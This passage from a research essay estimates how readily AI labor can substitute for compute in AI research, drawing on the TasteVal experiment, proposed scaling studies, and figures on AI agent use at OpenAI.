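In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran an experiment close to what Cunningham and colleagues suggest. They gave AI systems eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or training a language model, each with a budget of 40 hours on one H100. The system under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results. A second AI system, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code, so differences in coding ability didn't affect the comparison. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and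 the best human attempt was the baseline.

Their main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the compute the baseline needed to reach a score divided by the compute the AI system needed to reach it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

This measure is well suited to estimating σ. It compares equal results, so nobody has to decide how much better one score is than another, and λ drops out. With γ = 0.5, doubling labor would cut the compute needed for the same result by these factors:

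| σ | Compute multiplier from twice the labor |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2.58 | 3.4 |

The differences are much larger than those in research effort, although results measured in compute are also noisier.

As labor grows without limit, the compute multiplier approaches the same value as the ceiling on research effort. If we treat Opus 5.5 as equivalent to a larger number of human experts, its multiplier of 2.3 means the ceiling is at least 2.3 times the experts' level. With γ = 0.5, σ must then be at least 0.55. But the bottom of the interval, 1.15, implies only that σ is at least 0.17. This is weak evidence, and it also relies on the assumption that better thinking is equivalent to more thinking.

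Jaffe and Sherburn also varied the amount of thinking directly. They compared Opus 5.0 at its highest reasoning setting with a version that had to keep working while each experiment ran, until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the experiment had finished. The second version often predicted results in advance, set conditions for stopping an experiment early, and searched the literature more widely, which are the ways labor is supposed to replace compute. It was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the first, at a 53% higher total cost, but the 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no gain.

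This one comparison can't identify σ, for the same reason that randomizing only compute can't. A fuller study would cross several amounts of AI labor with several compute budgets, and the interval from this comparison gives a rough idea of how many runs that would take. If each version had six runs on each of the six tasks, the interval implies that the spread between runs was about 1 in the logarithm of compute. With γ = 0.5 and σ near 1, this is equivalent to 0.5 in the logarithm of research effort, the value assumed in the table of team numbers.

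The tasks also limit what such an experiment can show. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the AI systems' submissions by novelty. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. With 40 GPU-hours, the AI systems and the experts mostly combined or adjusted known methods. σ could be quite different in a search for something like the Transformer.

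### Whether experiments have to grow with the frontier

An experiment this small can't distinguish between the raw-compute and frontier-experiments versions. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4.5's final training run used at least two million times as many GPU-hours as one attempt at a TasteVal task.

Ho and Whitfill suggested scaling studies, which test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. With a suitable design, these could estimate α, the power that relates the size of a useful experiment to the size of a frontier run. Researchers would train models with a set of candidate ideas at many sizes, then find the smallest size at which the ranking of the ideas reliably predicts their ranking at a chosen target size. They would then repeat this for a target ten times as large. α is 0 (the raw-compute version) if the smallest size stays the same, 1 (the frontier-experiments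 version) if it grows tenfold, and between 0 and 1 if it grows by less.

The candidate ideas would have to include some that failed in small tests. A list taken from published papers would leave out ideas that help only at large scale, because researchers probably dropped them early, and small experiments would then look more reliable than they are. Very few organizations could test ideas at the frontier because, as Ho and Whitfill point out, each test takes enough compute for a frontier training run. Everyone else would have to estimate α on smaller models and assume that it stays the same at larger scales.

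### Adding AI labor to the panel

A better panel of labs would still be useful because it would cover real research at full scale. It would need to count researchers separately from other staff and record experimental compute for each year. For the years after 2024, it would also need to include AI labor as a separate input.

Leaving out AI labor could cause a large error. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight-hour days of an AI agent running) for every workday of human labor. If an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, total research labor would be 4.1 times the human part, and a panel that counted only people would overstate compute per unit of labor by a factor of 4.1. Suppose AI labor grew from almost nothing to this level in a year when the relative price, w/r, rose 1.7-fold. The error would add ln 4.1 / ln 1.7, or about 2.7, to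 the slope for that year, which is more than the entire raw-compute estimate of σ. The error would be smaller if an agent's day is worth less than a person's. Cheap AI labor also lowers the average cost of labor, and leaving that out would bias the slope downward.

One way to include AI labor is to make L a CES function of human and AI labor, with its own elasticity. This requires a quantity and a price for AI labor, and even the quantity is hard to choose. One candidate is internal coding inference, which grew 100-fold as a share of OpenAI's research compute. But over the same six months, the company's use of agentic tokens grew only about 22-fold, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the research department's median token use rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. These series cover different people and periods, but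 the choice between them could greatly change the measured growth of AI labor. Token counts also don't measure quality, since a better model can do more with the same number of tokens. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* instead multiplies physical compute by how much research AI does per unit of compute, which is closer to the AI labor input in the CES function but much harder to observe.

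Prices are a little easier to measure. In August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. By comparison, the worked example for 2024 uses illustrative pay of $875,000 a year, or about $3,500 per working day. AI labor is therefore no longer a negligible part of the cost of research labor, although inference may cost OpenAI much less than its list prices.

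### What labs could publish

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research. Three closely match what the panel needs, and the table includes the paper's ratings of how easily labs could collect each one and how commercially sensitive it is.

| Metric | Available so far | Missing | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
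|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AI researchers | Mostly total staff | Researchers without product and business staff, by year | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Compute by use | Partial splits for a few companies; growth of internal coding inference at OpenAI | Yearly amounts for experiments, final runs and AI labor | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute's share of R&D spending | Outside estimates and some company filings | A consistent series for each lab | High | Moderate |

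Even the new figures from OpenAI don't fill these gaps. OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute going to coding inference rose 100-fold, but doesn't give the share itself. It must have started at 1% or less, since a share can't exceed 100%, but it could now be anywhere from a tiny fraction to nearly all of research compute. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. It reports that experiments per active experimenter, a measure close to the ratio in the frontier-experiments version, reached a record in August 2026. But it doesn't say how large the experiments were, and its compute had grown too.

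Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive metrics, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect the labs but would be of little use for estimating σ, because they provide only one observation a year and hide all the differences between firms. For estimating σ, it would be better if each lab gave its own figures to an auditor or government body, which could run the regressions and publish only the estimates and their standard errors.
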